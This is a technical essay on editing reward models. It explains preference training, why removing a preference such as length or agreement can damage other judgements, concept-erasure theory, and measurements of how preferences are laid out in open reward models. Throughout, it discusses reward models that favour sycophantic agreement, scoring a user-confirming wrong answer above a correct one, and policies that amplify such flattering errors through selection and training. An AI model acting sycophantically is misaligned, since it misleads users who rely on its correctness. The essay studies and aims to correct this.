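# Why changing a reward model's preferences can disturb its general capabilities

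## Reward models, and what it means to edit one

A reward model, sometimes called a preference model, is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score. Developers train it on human comparisons, so that the responses people prefer score higher. Developers mainly use reward models to make AI assistants. An assistant begins as a language model that only continues text, and developers then train it to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

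Reward models also learn unintended tendencies. Many give higher scores to responses that are long, use Markdown lists, or agree with the user. Any systematic tendency to score responses with some attribute higher or lower counts as a preference, whether or not it is wanted. A developer who finds an unwanted preference would like to change it without affecting anything else. In practice, the change often shifts another preference too, or makes the model worse at telling good answers from bad.

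Suppose a user writes, "I get 398 for 17 × 24, is that right?" One response confirms the figure, and another gives the correct product, 408. A reward model that favours agreement may wrongly score the first response higher. But if the user had written 408, the confirming response would have been correct, and an edit that simply lowers the score for agreement would make the model worse at a comparison it previously got right.

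### From language model to scorer

The raw material is a pretrained language model, a network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word. Text passes through it in a stack of layers, and at each layer every word position carries a long list of numbers, its activation. In an ordinary language model the final activation goes through an output matrix that gives every word in the vocabulary a score. A reward model keeps the stack, which then goes by the name of backbone, and replaces the output matrix with a much smaller part, the reward head. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for looking inside reward models, writes the head as a single linear function:

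r = w · h + b

Here h is the backbone's activation at the last position of the text, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w · h is the sum of the entries of h, each multiplied by its weight. The vector w is the reward direction. The score rises when h moves along w and doesn't change when h moves at right angles to it. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, an open reward model that researchers often study, h has 4,096 entries, so the head has a few thousand parameters, while the backbone has about eight billion. The backbone's information about a response can affect the score only through those 4,096 entries.

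ArmoRM, another open model, has a head with nineteen outputs for different objectives and a gate that mixes them according to the prompt. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, also describes generative reward models, which write out a critique in words. The trouble with editing is easiest to see in the single-score model, which is the simplest design.

### Training on pairs

The training data consist of triples: a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2, a widely used open dataset, has about 77,000 of them. The standard way to learn from such pairs goes back to a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It takes the probability that the chosen response beats the rejected one to be

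P(y⁺ beats y⁻ | x) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the two scores are equal, the probability is one half; a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training lowers the average of

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

over all the pairs. A pair with the chosen response ahead by 2 contributes 0.13 to the sum, a tie contributes 0.69, and a pair with the wrong response ahead by 2 contributes 2.13. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly therefore pull hardest on the weights.

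These formulas depend only on the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to every score leaves that difference unchanged, since (r⁺ + 5) − (r⁻ + 5) = r⁺ − r⁻, so all rankings, probabilities and losses stay the same. For the same reason, they are unaffected by the constant b in the head and by any shift that depends only on the prompt, which both responses in a pair share. A lower average score after an edit is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the edit changed any preferences. Doubling every score, however, keeps every ranking but turns a 73% preference into an 88% one.

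The loss also doesn't depend on why a response was chosen. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites a count across open preference datasets in which the longer response was chosen 56 to 63% of the time. "Longer is better" is a poor rule, but it predicts the choice better than chance, so training can lower the loss by building it into the model. The trained models follow length much more closely than this mild imbalance would justify. A preference for agreement can arise in the same way. If annotators chose the agreeing response somewhat more often, perhaps because users are often right and perhaps because people like hearing agreement, then a score that rises with agreement fits the data better than one that does not.

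### Competence as well as taste

A reward model needs abilities as well as tastes. Taste can't determine whether 17 × 24 is 398. To score a correct proof above a flawed one, the model needs an h that differs between the two in a way that w can pick up, and this requires something close to the ability to check a proof. General competence, the ability to rank better responses above worse ones across many kinds of task, consists largely of abilities like this.

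Most of what a reward model knows comes from pretraining. Tens of thousands of comparisons can hardly teach arithmetic, chemistry and Python to a network that lacks them. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models from different backbones on the same preference data, and for some subjects the backbone overwhelmingly determined the result. In mathematics, reward models that started from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a small model that is strong in mathematics, beat reward models ten times their size that started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

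A reward model's preferences also come partly from pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on two backbones, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, with the same preference data and settings. They then had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher ("love", "friends"), and the Llama-based ones ranked words about individual achievement higher ("success", "capability"). The gap narrowed early in training but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. It took roughly 100,000 preference pairs to mitigate the difference between Gemma and Llama, and in an exploratory run with a third backbone, Qwen, even that many did not close the gap. These results are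 for one-word answers, and it is less certain how much of the difference persists in paragraph-length responses. Still, an unwanted preference may not come from the preference data at all, in which case cleaning the data will not fully remove it. And since a reward model's capabilities and preferences both depend on the same backbone and the same h, there is no guarantee that a developer can change one without affecting the other.

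### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection, which doesn't change any weights. A language model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the one with the highest score.

The other use of a reward model is to train a language model, called the policy, which learns from the scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), samples responses from the policy, has the reward model score them, and adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy to the preference pairs without a separate reward model; the reward is implicit in the policy's own probabilities. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those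 whose reward is above the group's average.

RLHF normally includes a penalty for drifting away from the model the policy started as. With that penalty, Christian and colleagues note, the ideal end point has a closed form:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( β · r(x, y) ) / Z(x)

π₀ is the starting model, π the trained policy, and Z(x) a number that makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. The constant β grows as the penalty weakens. For any two responses, the odds of the first against the second equal their old odds times exp( β · (r₁ − r₂) ). Constants drop out again, as they did in training, but the size of the gaps now matters a great deal. With β at 1, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7 and a gap of 3 multiplies them by 20. An edit that halved every gap would leave every ranking intact and still produce a noticeably different policy.

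### Where a developer can intervene

A developer can change a reward model's preferences through its training data, by collecting new pairs, removing some, or weighting some more than others, and then retraining. Wang and colleagues estimate how each of 74,508 Skywork pairs affects a reward model's dependence on length and formatting, turn the estimates into weights, and retrain on the weighted set. About 5% of pairs get negative weights, and for these they swap the chosen and rejected labels. Changing the data addresses the cause of a preference when the data are the cause, but it gives the developer only loose control, because the developer chooses the pairs and gradient descent determines how the network fits them.

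Further training of a finished reward model changes its weights directly, usually with a small set of comparison pairs that target the unwanted preference. This takes fewer resources than retraining from scratch but, as with retraining, may change more than the targeted preference.

One can also leave the weights unchanged and edit the activations while the model runs. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, set chosen neurons to zero, mainly to find out what depends on them. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, edit h just before it reaches the head. They estimate a direction that represents an attribute such as verbosity, then subtract the part of h that lies along it. These edits are quick and reversible and need little labelled data, but they assume that the preference can be located in the activations.

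A smaller edit is to replace only the head's vector w, which gives different scores for the same activations. This leaves the backbone and its knowledge unchanged, but the new head can only use distinctions that a weighted sum of the entries in h can already pick out.

The last option is to leave the reward model unchanged and correct its output, for instance by subtracting a penalty for each word. This requires no access to the network, but it does require measuring the attribute, which is easy for length but hard for agreement. Fein and colleagues also point out that developers tend to fit such corrections on scores pooled across many prompts, while selection and training compare responses to the same prompt. A correction that removes the correlation between attribute and score in the pooled data may not remove it among responses to the same prompt.

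### Three ways an edit can go wrong

When an edit has off-target effects, one of three rather different things may have happened.

Editing one preference may also change another. For example, a developer who reduces the model's preference for agreement may find that it now scores polite responses lower or curt ones higher. The model may be no less accurate on any test, but the developer did not intend this change.

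The model's ranking accuracy may have fallen, meaning that it now puts more wrong answers above right ones, perhaps in an area that seems unrelated to agreement, such as code.

A policy trained on the edited reward may also come out worse than one trained on the original. Either of the other two disturbances can cause this, but it can also happen when no rankings change, because training depends on the size of the gaps between scores and can lead the policy to high-scoring responses of a kind that no test set covers. Conversely, a reward model's loss of accuracy on hard chemistry questions may have no effect on a policy that is never given one.

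Researchers mostly measure the second kind of disturbance, because good benchmarks exist for it. RewardBench, from 2024, is the oldest one in common use. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes it as 2,985 prompts, each with one better and one worse response, in four groups (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning). The model gets a point when it gives the better response a higher score, so guessing gets 50%.

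Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to be harder than the original RewardBench, and models score about 20 points lower on it on average. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them written by people and new to benchmarks, in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties. In the first five, each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. In the ties domain, a prompt such as "Name a color of the rainbow" has several equally good answers. A model does well if it scores all of them above all the wrong ones and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Standard benchmarks rarely take the size of score gaps into account.

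*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is the most useful of the three for anyone who edits preferences, because its design separates substance from style. It used one language model to write both the right and the wrong response, so that the two often differ only in a small error, and then to rewrite each in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown. Pairing each right version with each wrong version gives nine comparisons. "Normal" accuracy covers the comparisons in which the styles match. In the "easy" ones the right response has the more elaborate style, and in the "hard" ones the wrong response does. In an example about Schrödinger's cat, one reward model gave 4.48 to a response that correctly says the cat illustrates superposition. The same response with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which is wrong, scored 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong response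 scored 4.66. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the model gave the right response a 50.2% chance of being preferred to the first wrong one, but gave the longer wrong response a 54.5% chance of being preferred to the right one, so a mild preference for length was enough to outweigh its very slight preference for the correct answer.

A single accuracy figure can hide a large loss on one kind of prompt. The reweighting by Wang and colleagues lowered overall accuracy on RM-Bench by only 0.4 points and raised hard accuracy by 14.2 points, as intended. But one part of the safety domain consists of harmless prompts that sound alarming, where the right response helps and the wrong one refuses. On the easy comparisons there, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%, close to guessing. Helpful responses tend to be longer than refusals, so a model that had learned to discount length lost a cue that was useful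 here. The drop on RewardBench 2 was also small, at 1.4 points.

Even a fine-grained accuracy figure doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. When Fein and colleagues removed directions from five reward models, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed within a point of its original value, but the average gap between chosen and rejected responses generally shrank. They interpret the smaller gap as a sign that the edits succeeded in removing inflated rewards for surface features. That may be right, but the change in gap would also affect a policy trained on the scores.

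The effect of a reward model's mistakes also depends on which responses are compared. Suppose 5% of a policy's responses contain some flattering error, and the reward model scores those responses above all others. If we draw two responses at random, the error decides the ranking in fewer than one pair in ten. If we draw sixteen and keep the one with the highest score, it contains the error 56% of the time, because that is how often at least one of the sixteen does. Selecting high-scoring responses therefore amplifies the reward model's worst mistakes, and training a policy on its scores amplifies them even more.

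Benchmark scores predict how well a reward model works in use fairly well for best-of-N, but much less well for PPO. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among sixteen responses on seven tasks, and the results correlated with RewardBench 2 scores at 0.87. They also ran PPO with seventeen reward models. Poor reward models gave poor policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark gave policies of about the same quality, provided that the reward model and the policy came from the same model family. When the families differed, high-scoring reward models often failed to help. Frick and colleagues had earlier found that among the top models of 2024, higher RewardBench scores went with worse RLHF results. A drop in accuracy after an edit is therefore a sign that a policy trained with the edited model may be worse, but unchanged accuracy is only weak evidence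 that the policy will be as good.

### What should happen to agreement?

All of this assumes that the developer can say what the edited model should do. For agreement that is surprisingly hard.

Suppose a reward model gives κ points for a correct response and λ points for one that agrees with the user, and ignores everything else. When the user is right, the correct response also agrees with them, so it outscores an incorrect response that disagrees by κ + λ. When the user is wrong, the correct response disagrees with them, so its margin over an incorrect response that agrees is κ − λ. If κ is 1 and λ is 1.5, the model prefers the correct response by 2.5 when the user is right, but prefers the incorrect one by 0.5 when the user is wrong. The obvious edit is to set λ to zero, after which the model prefers the correct response by 1 in both cases.

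The edit appears to achieve its aim completely, but it also reduces the margin in favour of correct agreement from 2.5 to 1, so the Bradley–Terry probability for a pair that needed no correction drops from 92% to 73%. No ranking gets worse in this toy model, but in a real one, where dozens of other factors influence the score, some correct responses that agree with the user would now lose their comparisons. Whether that counts as damage or as the removal of an undeserved bonus depends on what the edit was meant to do.

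The harder case is a question the model cannot answer, where κ is close to zero. If users are right about such questions four times out of five, a model that favours agreement ranks correctly 80% of the time. Setting λ to zero reduces its accuracy to chance, because the edit discards the evidence in the user's opinion. Rewarding agreement only when the user is right would be better, but that requires knowing when the user is right, which is an ability the edit should leave unchanged.

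Fein and colleagues avoid the hard case by testing only on questions that a reward model gets right when the user offers no opinion. The model should then side with the user when, and only when, the user suggests the correct answer. They found no linear edit that reduced agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with correct ones or making the model worse in some other way. They conclude that the reward models represent agreement along the same direction as useful signals.

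Some neural networks do represent deserved and undeserved agreement separately. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) found separate directions in ordinary language models for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise of the user, and showed that each can be strengthened or weakened without affecting the other two. Those models output a score for every word in the vocabulary, whereas a reward model outputs a single number. Its training never required it to distinguish deserved from undeserved agreement, only to get enough of the pairs right.

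## Theory: how an edit to one preference reaches others

A single-score reward model scores a response with one weighted sum, w · h, where h is the backbone's output vector and w is the reward head's weight vector. The side effects of an edit therefore depend on which directions in h represent which attributes, and how much weight w gives each direction. We can work out much about these effects with simple algebra, without running experiments.

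### Removing a direction

Suppose a developer has found a direction in h that represents an unwanted attribute. Call it p, and scale it to length 1. The product p · h measures how far an activation lies along p, and direction removal subtracts that component:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

Afterwards p · h′ is zero for every response, so the responses no longer differ along p. Fein and colleagues use this edit, with an optional strength α in front of the subtracted term. Putting h′ into the reward head gives

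w · h′ + b = w · h − (p · h)(p · w) + b = w′ · h + b, where w′ = w − (p · w) p.

So the edited model gives exactly the same scores as a model with untouched activations and a different reward head. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced a repeated version of this edit in *Null It Out* and pointed out the same equivalence for classifiers. Projecting every input gives the same result as multiplying the projection into the weights once. The backbone's knowledge survives either way. If its activations differed between a valid proof and a flawed one, they still do. The edit changes only how much that difference affects the score, so restoring the original w undoes the damage completely.

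By the same algebra, if the activations of two responses differ by d, the edit changes the gap between their scores by −(p · w)(p · d). The factor p · w is how much the score relied on the direction, and p · d is how much the two responses differ along it. Removal therefore changes no scores when p is at right angles to w, even if the attribute shows clearly in the activations, and it leaves the gap between two responses unchanged when they don't differ along p. Side effects occur in pairs that differ along p for some reason other than the attribute the developer had in mind.

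None of this holds for an edit in an earlier layer. Nadaf writes the final activation as a sum of what each layer adds, which splits the score exactly into one contribution per layer. But each layer computes its contribution from the output of the layers before it. A direction removed after layer 10 of 32 is missing from the input of the next 22 layers, which may then compute something different. Nadaf notes that a component's contribution to the score is therefore a different quantity from the effect of removing it. An early edit can change what h contains, and in general no new w can reproduce or repair that change.

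*LEACE* (2023) gives an idea of how far early edits can reach. The paper removed linear information about parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the input to every layer of several language models, then measured how well the models still predicted text, in bits per byte, where lower is better. LLaMA 7B's score rose from 0.69 to 1.73. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69, so the damage depends much more on what later layers use the directions for than on how many are removed. A cruder method of removing the same information raised the score to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 of a baseline that uses only word frequencies. Almost every prediction depends on parts of speech, so removing a preference for Markdown lists would presumably do less damage, but the developer can't tell from w how much it would do.

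### A worked example

Suppose an activation has only two entries. The first, quality, is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second, agreement, is 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. With w = (1, 0.5), correctness earns 1 point and agreement earns half a point.

Suppose a developer knows the axes and removes p = (0, 1). Then p · w = 0.5, so w′ = (1, 0.5) − 0.5 × (0, 1) = (1, 0). The edit removes agreement's effect on the reward and leaves quality's effect unchanged.

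In a real model nobody knows the axes, so the developer has to estimate p from examples. A common method, which Fein and colleagues use, is to average the activations of examples with the attribute and subtract the average for those without it. Suppose that in the examples 90% of the agreeing answers are correct but only 15% of the disagreeing ones are. The two averages then differ by 0.75 in quality as well as by 1 in agreement. Scaling (0.75, 1) to length 1 gives p = (0.6, 0.8), which includes a quality component. Then p · w = 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, and w′ = (1, 0.5) − (0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, −0.3). The weight on quality has fallen by 60%, and the model now penalises agreement.

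| Score gap between | Before the edit | After removing (0, 1) | After removing (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a correct answer that agrees and a wrong one that disagrees | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| a correct answer that disagrees and a wrong one that agrees | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| a correct and a wrong answer that both agree | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| an agreeing and a disagreeing answer, both correct | 0.5 | 0 | −0.3 |

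A developer worried about sycophancy is most likely to test the comparison in the second row, where the slanted edit looks like an improvement, from 0.5 to 0.7. The damage is in the first row, which had no problem before the edit. No ranking of correct against wrong answers flips in this tiny model, but the first row's remaining lead of 0.1 is easily reversed. If other differences between the two answers shift their gap at random with a standard deviation of 1, the correct, agreeing answer wins 93% of the time before the edit and 54% after it.

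A classifier trained to detect agreement can also rely on quality, even when agreement is visible directly, so using its weights as p may not avoid the slant. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They took the most favourable case, in which a concept has its own separate features and those features alone identify it perfectly. If the task's features also line up with the concept on the examples nearest the decision boundary, a classifier that maximises its margin will use them too, because doing so widens the margin. Removing the classifier's direction can then create a bias in a model that had none. In the two-entry example, a reward model with w = (1, 0), which ignores agreement, ends up with w = (0.64, −0.48) after someone removes (0.6, 0.8) as a precaution. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, repeated removal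 destroyed more of the task's features as the correlation between concept and task rose, until the classifier was guessing.

Choosing the examples carefully gives better protection. Fein and colleagues estimate their length direction from a concise and a verbose version of the same correct answer, so correctness can't affect the average difference. But they produce the verbose version by asking for more explanation and additional context, so the direction may contain some of both. They estimate their agreement direction by comparing answers that match the user's suggestion with answers that don't, which keeps correctness out only if the matching answers are right as often as the others.

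Even with well-chosen examples, there may be no single direction that represents a preference. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied a related practice, adding a direction to a language model's activations, on 36 datasets of assistant behaviour. This worked more reliably when the differences between individual pairs of examples pointed roughly the same way. Braun attributes the failures to behaviours that a straight line approximates badly. Different prompt wordings also produced noticeably different directions for the same behaviour, and these worked about equally well. If the same is true of removing a direction, two developers could both succeed in removing the same preference but cause different off-target effects.

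### Where entanglement comes from

Two preferences are entangled under an editing method if the method can't change one without changing the other. A preference and a capability can be entangled in the same way. At least four conditions cause entanglement, and a remedy for one often doesn't fix another.

Attributes that occur together in the preference data become entangled because training does little to separate them. If polite answers are usually also accurate, a head that rewards either attribute will fit most pairs, and in practice the weight tends to spread over both. Kumar and colleagues prove a version of this for classifiers, showing that with enough correlation, training uses the unwanted feature even when the proper features would classify every example correctly. The other weights are then fitted with that feature present, and they stay the same when an edit removes it. This kind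 of entanglement comes from the sample, so pairs in which politeness and accuracy vary independently would break it, both in training and in the estimation of p.

Better data would not help against superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) and *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) study it in small networks that compress a long list of feature values into a shorter one and then reconstruct the original. If a network represents no more features than it has dimensions, the features' vectors can all be at right angles, but with more features some vectors must overlap. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the overlaps with an interference matrix, whose off-diagonal entries show how much one feature's vector resembles another's. These entries grow as the compression gets tighter.

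For example, suppose the vectors of three features lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that each has a cosine of −0.5 with the other two. If the head gives the first feature a weight of 1 and an edit removes that feature's direction, the weight of each of the others rises by 0.5, even if the three features never occur together in any text. No edit to the head can change only one of these weights, because the three vectors add up to zero, and so the weights that any w gives them must also add up to zero.

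With 4,096 dimensions, the effect could be much milder. Two directions picked at random in such a space have a typical cosine of about 1/64, so removing a feature of weight 1 would change the weight of each unrelated feature by around 0.016. Random overlaps would change many judgements slightly, but they would not explain a large loss in one domain well. That would require features that lie close together. How real networks arrange their features is uncertain. *Toy Models of Superposition* presents superposition itself as likely to carry over from small networks to large ones, but treats the geometry as much less certain. It also predicts neurons that respond to several unrelated features. Researchers do observe such neurons in large networks, and setting one to zero disturbs all of those features.

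Even if every feature has its own perpendicular axis and the developer knows them all, the model still produces only one score, and its head gives each feature the same weight for every prompt. Length should be weighted differently in a request for a one-line summary than in a request for a tutorial, but a linear head can't do this unless the backbone supplies separate features for "long where length is wanted" and "long where it isn't". Training on pairs doesn't require such features, because an intermediate weight already gets most pairs right. An edit that corrects the weight for summaries then makes it worse for tutorials. Models with several outputs and a gate, such as ArmoRM, relax this constraint by letting the weights depend on the prompt.

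Finally, the attribute may be evidence of quality. A longer answer often contains more information, and a user's opinion is informative about questions on which users are mostly right. Such a correlation can look the same in the data as an accidental one, but it will still hold when the model is in use, so balancing the data to make the model ignore it will make the model judge worse. Fein and colleagues cite earlier work that splits the preference for length into the desirability of a response and the amount of information in it. An edit to length can keep the preference for information only if the amount of information is also represented somewhere else in h.

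### What concept erasure guarantees

Research on concept erasure shows how much an edit of this kind must change a model's activations. The field grew out of attempts to stop classifiers from using attributes such as gender. The goal is to transform activations so that no linear classifier can detect a chosen concept better than one that always makes the same guess. This property is usually called linear guardedness.

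Iterative null-space projection (INLP), a method from Ravfogel and colleagues, trains a linear classifier to predict a concept, removes the classifier's direction from the representations, and repeats until no linear classifier beats guessing the majority class. On a set of word vectors, 35 rounds reduced the accuracy of a linear gender classifier from 100% to 49.3%, but a small non-linear network could still predict gender with 85% accuracy. The remaining non-linear information matters little at the last layer of a reward model, because the head is linear. After an edit in an earlier layer, however, the rest of the backbone may be able to recover the information it removed.

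*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that removing the single direction between the two group averages guards about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbs the remaining space less. *LEACE* explains why by proving that linear guardedness holds exactly when every group has the same average activation, or equivalently when no entry of the activation has any covariance with the concept. For a concept with two values, such as agreeing and disagreeing, cancelling one difference of averages is therefore enough. The paper's method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), does this with the smallest possible average change to the activations. It rescales them so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation, projects them in that rescaled space, and then undoes the rescaling.

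Fein and colleagues also use the difference of averages as the direction they remove, so their edit is already a complete linear erasure on the examples used to compute that direction. This explains the negative weight in the worked example. After the edit, agreeing and disagreeing answers must have the same average score. Agreeing answers are correct far more often, so a head that rewards correctness at all can equalise the averages only by penalising agreement. With equal numbers of agreeing and disagreeing answers, LEACE turns w into (1, −0.75). This preserves the full weight on quality, but the ratio of the two weights is the same as in (0.4, −0.3), so all the rankings are the same too.

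The same requirement limits how well the score can track quality. Let ρ be the correlation between quality and the concept across the data. If a score has no covariance with the concept, its correlation with quality can't exceed √(1 − ρ²), because it can't track the part of quality that varies with the concept. In the example ρ is 0.75, so no erased score can have a correlation with quality above 0.66, whereas a head of (1, 0) would reach 1. This limit applies to every method of erasure. It only indirectly limits how often the score ranks a pair correctly, which is why the toy model could keep every ranking of correct over wrong while its margins nearly vanished. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) draws the same distinction, noting that a linear score can still be informative about rankings when group averages are equal. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) also finds what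 looks like an inherent trade-off in the more general setting of information theory.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested how erasing one attribute affects a classifier's accuracy on another as the correlation between them changes. They trained a classifier to tell happy tweets from sad ones, varied the share of happy tweets that came from writers of African American English, and gave the sad tweets the opposite mix. They then erased information about the writer's dialect and refitted the last layer. When dialect and sentiment were independent, accuracy fell from 76% to 75%. It fell by 4 points at a 60–40 split, by 15 at 70–30, and by 17 at 80–20, from 84% to 67%. Some of that last drop is expected, since dialect alone would predict sentiment 80% of the time in such data. But a classifier that only ignored dialect should have stayed near 75%, as in the balanced case, so the erasure seems to have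 removed information about sentiment too.

When the correlation is moderate and the edit is small, the loss of performance can be small too. *LEACE* erased gender from the final activations of BERT, an older language model, and the accuracy of a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised a profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier afterwards raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. A developer who retrains the reward head after an edit should expect something similar, because the new weights can use whatever traces of the attribute remain.

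Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, present SPLICE, a method that erases the concept while leaving the covariance between the activations and the task label unchanged. This is possible as long as the concept and the label don't depend on the same direction once the activations have been rescaled. Holstege et al. also prove that all methods that remove the same direction lead to identical predictions if one refits the last layer without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). A reward model usually keeps its old head after an edit, so the choice of method does matter there. But SPLICE can't raise the cap on correlation. In the two-entry example, it gives weights of about (3.2, −2.4), which again have the same ratio.

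All these methods erase information about agreement, but curing sycophancy doesn't require that. The ideal head, (1, 0), still gives agreeing answers a higher average score, because more of them are correct. The edit should remove any difference in score between agreeing and disagreeing answers *of the same quality*. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes a version of erasure that applies the condition separately within each class of the task. Ravfogel and colleagues had earlier used a similar refinement, training each classifier on examples from one class at a time. In the worked example, the correct answers that agree and the correct answers that disagree differ by exactly (0, 1), so the conditional method finds the clean direction. It needs examples labelled for quality, and those labels have to come from a source other than the biased reward model.

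### When an edit should be harmless

The theory predicts that removing an attribute's direction p from the last layer causes no loss of competence if three fairly exact conditions hold. First, p must be at right angles to the direction q of every other attribute the score uses, because the edit changes the other attribute's weight by −(p · w)(p · q). One can check this by measuring angles in a trained model. Second, the attribute's correct weight must be the same on every kind of prompt. Third, the attribute must carry no information about quality that the rest of h lacks. Length in grade-school mathematics comes close to meeting all three conditions, since an answer of any length can be right and the model has other ways of checking it. An edit that meets them should still narrow the score gaps on pairs that the attribute used to help. These predictions cover only responses like those in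 the data. A policy trained on the edited score will produce different ones, for which the averages need not be equal.

Some cases can't be fixed by any edit of this type. If deserved and undeserved agreement move the activation along the same line, every head gives them the same weight, and the developer can only choose how much correct agreement to give up in exchange for fewer flattering errors. If agreement is the only evidence the model has about a hard question, removing it leaves the model with nothing to judge by. Neither more data for estimating p nor a better projection formula would help in either case. The developer would have to change the backbone so that the two kinds of agreement produce different activations, or so that the model can answer the question on its own, and then nothing guarantees that the rest of the model's knowledge is preserved.

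## Observation: how preferences are laid out inside trained reward models

In a trained reward model, we can measure how strongly the reward direction w picks up each attribute and how close the attributes' directions are to one another. Nadaf tried the reward-lens library on two open eight-billion-parameter models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, which outputs a single score, and ArmoRM, which has nineteen outputs. Each model scored about 695 pairs of responses from RewardBench, with 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness and 95 for verbosity.

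### Where the score forms

Each layer of these networks has two components. Attention moves information between word positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. Every component adds a vector to a running total, and h is the total after the last layer. The exact split of the score by layer, described earlier, therefore extends to single components:

r = b + w · e + Σ ( w · aₗ + w · mₗ )

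Here e is the vector with which the last position enters the first layer, aₗ and mₗ are what attention and the MLP add to it in layer l, and the sum runs over all layers. With 32 layers this gives 65 contributions. (A normalisation step just before the head complicates matters slightly, and Nadaf treats it as part of w.)

Adding up the contributions of the layers up to a given depth gives the score at that depth. Nadaf recorded the depth at which the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses first reached half its final size. In Skywork, this was 90% of the way through the network for helpfulness and safety, 91% for correctness and 93% for verbosity, or around the 29th of the 32 layers. In ArmoRM, the average ranged from 64% for correctness to 78% for safety, and individual pairs varied at least twice as much.

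This measurement only detects information that already lies along w. A middle layer could compute that a proof is flawed and store the result along another direction, and later layers could then move it towards w. So 0.90 is the depth at which the information reaches the reward direction, but the model may have computed it much earlier. A developer who wants to edit at layer 15 therefore can't use w to find the preference there. The ArmoRM figures should be read with additional caution because Nadaf measured them along the average of the model's nineteen output vectors, whereas its actual score weights the outputs differently for each prompt.

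Nadaf also listed the ten components that contributed most for each dimension and measured the overlap between two lists as the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either. For Skywork the average overlap was 0.88 and the minimum was 0.82, so any two lists shared at least nine components. ArmoRM's averages were between 0.50 and 0.58, with six to eight components in common. Skywork's higher overlap does not establish that its preferences are more entangled than ArmoRM's, because two preferences can pass through the same MLP along perpendicular directions. In both models, the last MLP was among the top ten for at least 192 of 200 pairs on every dimension, and a single MLP can write to all 4,096 entries of the activation. If two preferences use perpendicular directions there, an edit at the last layer could still separate them.

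### How close the directions lie

Nadaf estimated directions for six concepts in Skywork by averaging the differences between the activations of contrasting examples, then measured the cosine of the angle between each direction and w. To see how each concept affects the score, Nadaf added increasing amounts of its direction to the activation.

| Concept | Cosine with the reward direction | Change in score per unit added |
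|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.00 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.91 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.85 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.83 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.77 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.71 |

All six cosines are far above the roughly 0.016 typical of random directions. The score also rose in a nearly perfect straight line as Nadaf added more of a concept. Nadaf takes this as a strong sign that the model represents the concept as a linear direction, but the evidence is weaker than that, because the library adds the vector at the last layer by default. Adding α units of any vector v to h there changes w · h by α(w · v), which is a straight line whatever v represents. The slopes in the table are all about 2.9 times the cosines, as one would expect if both columns contained the same information.

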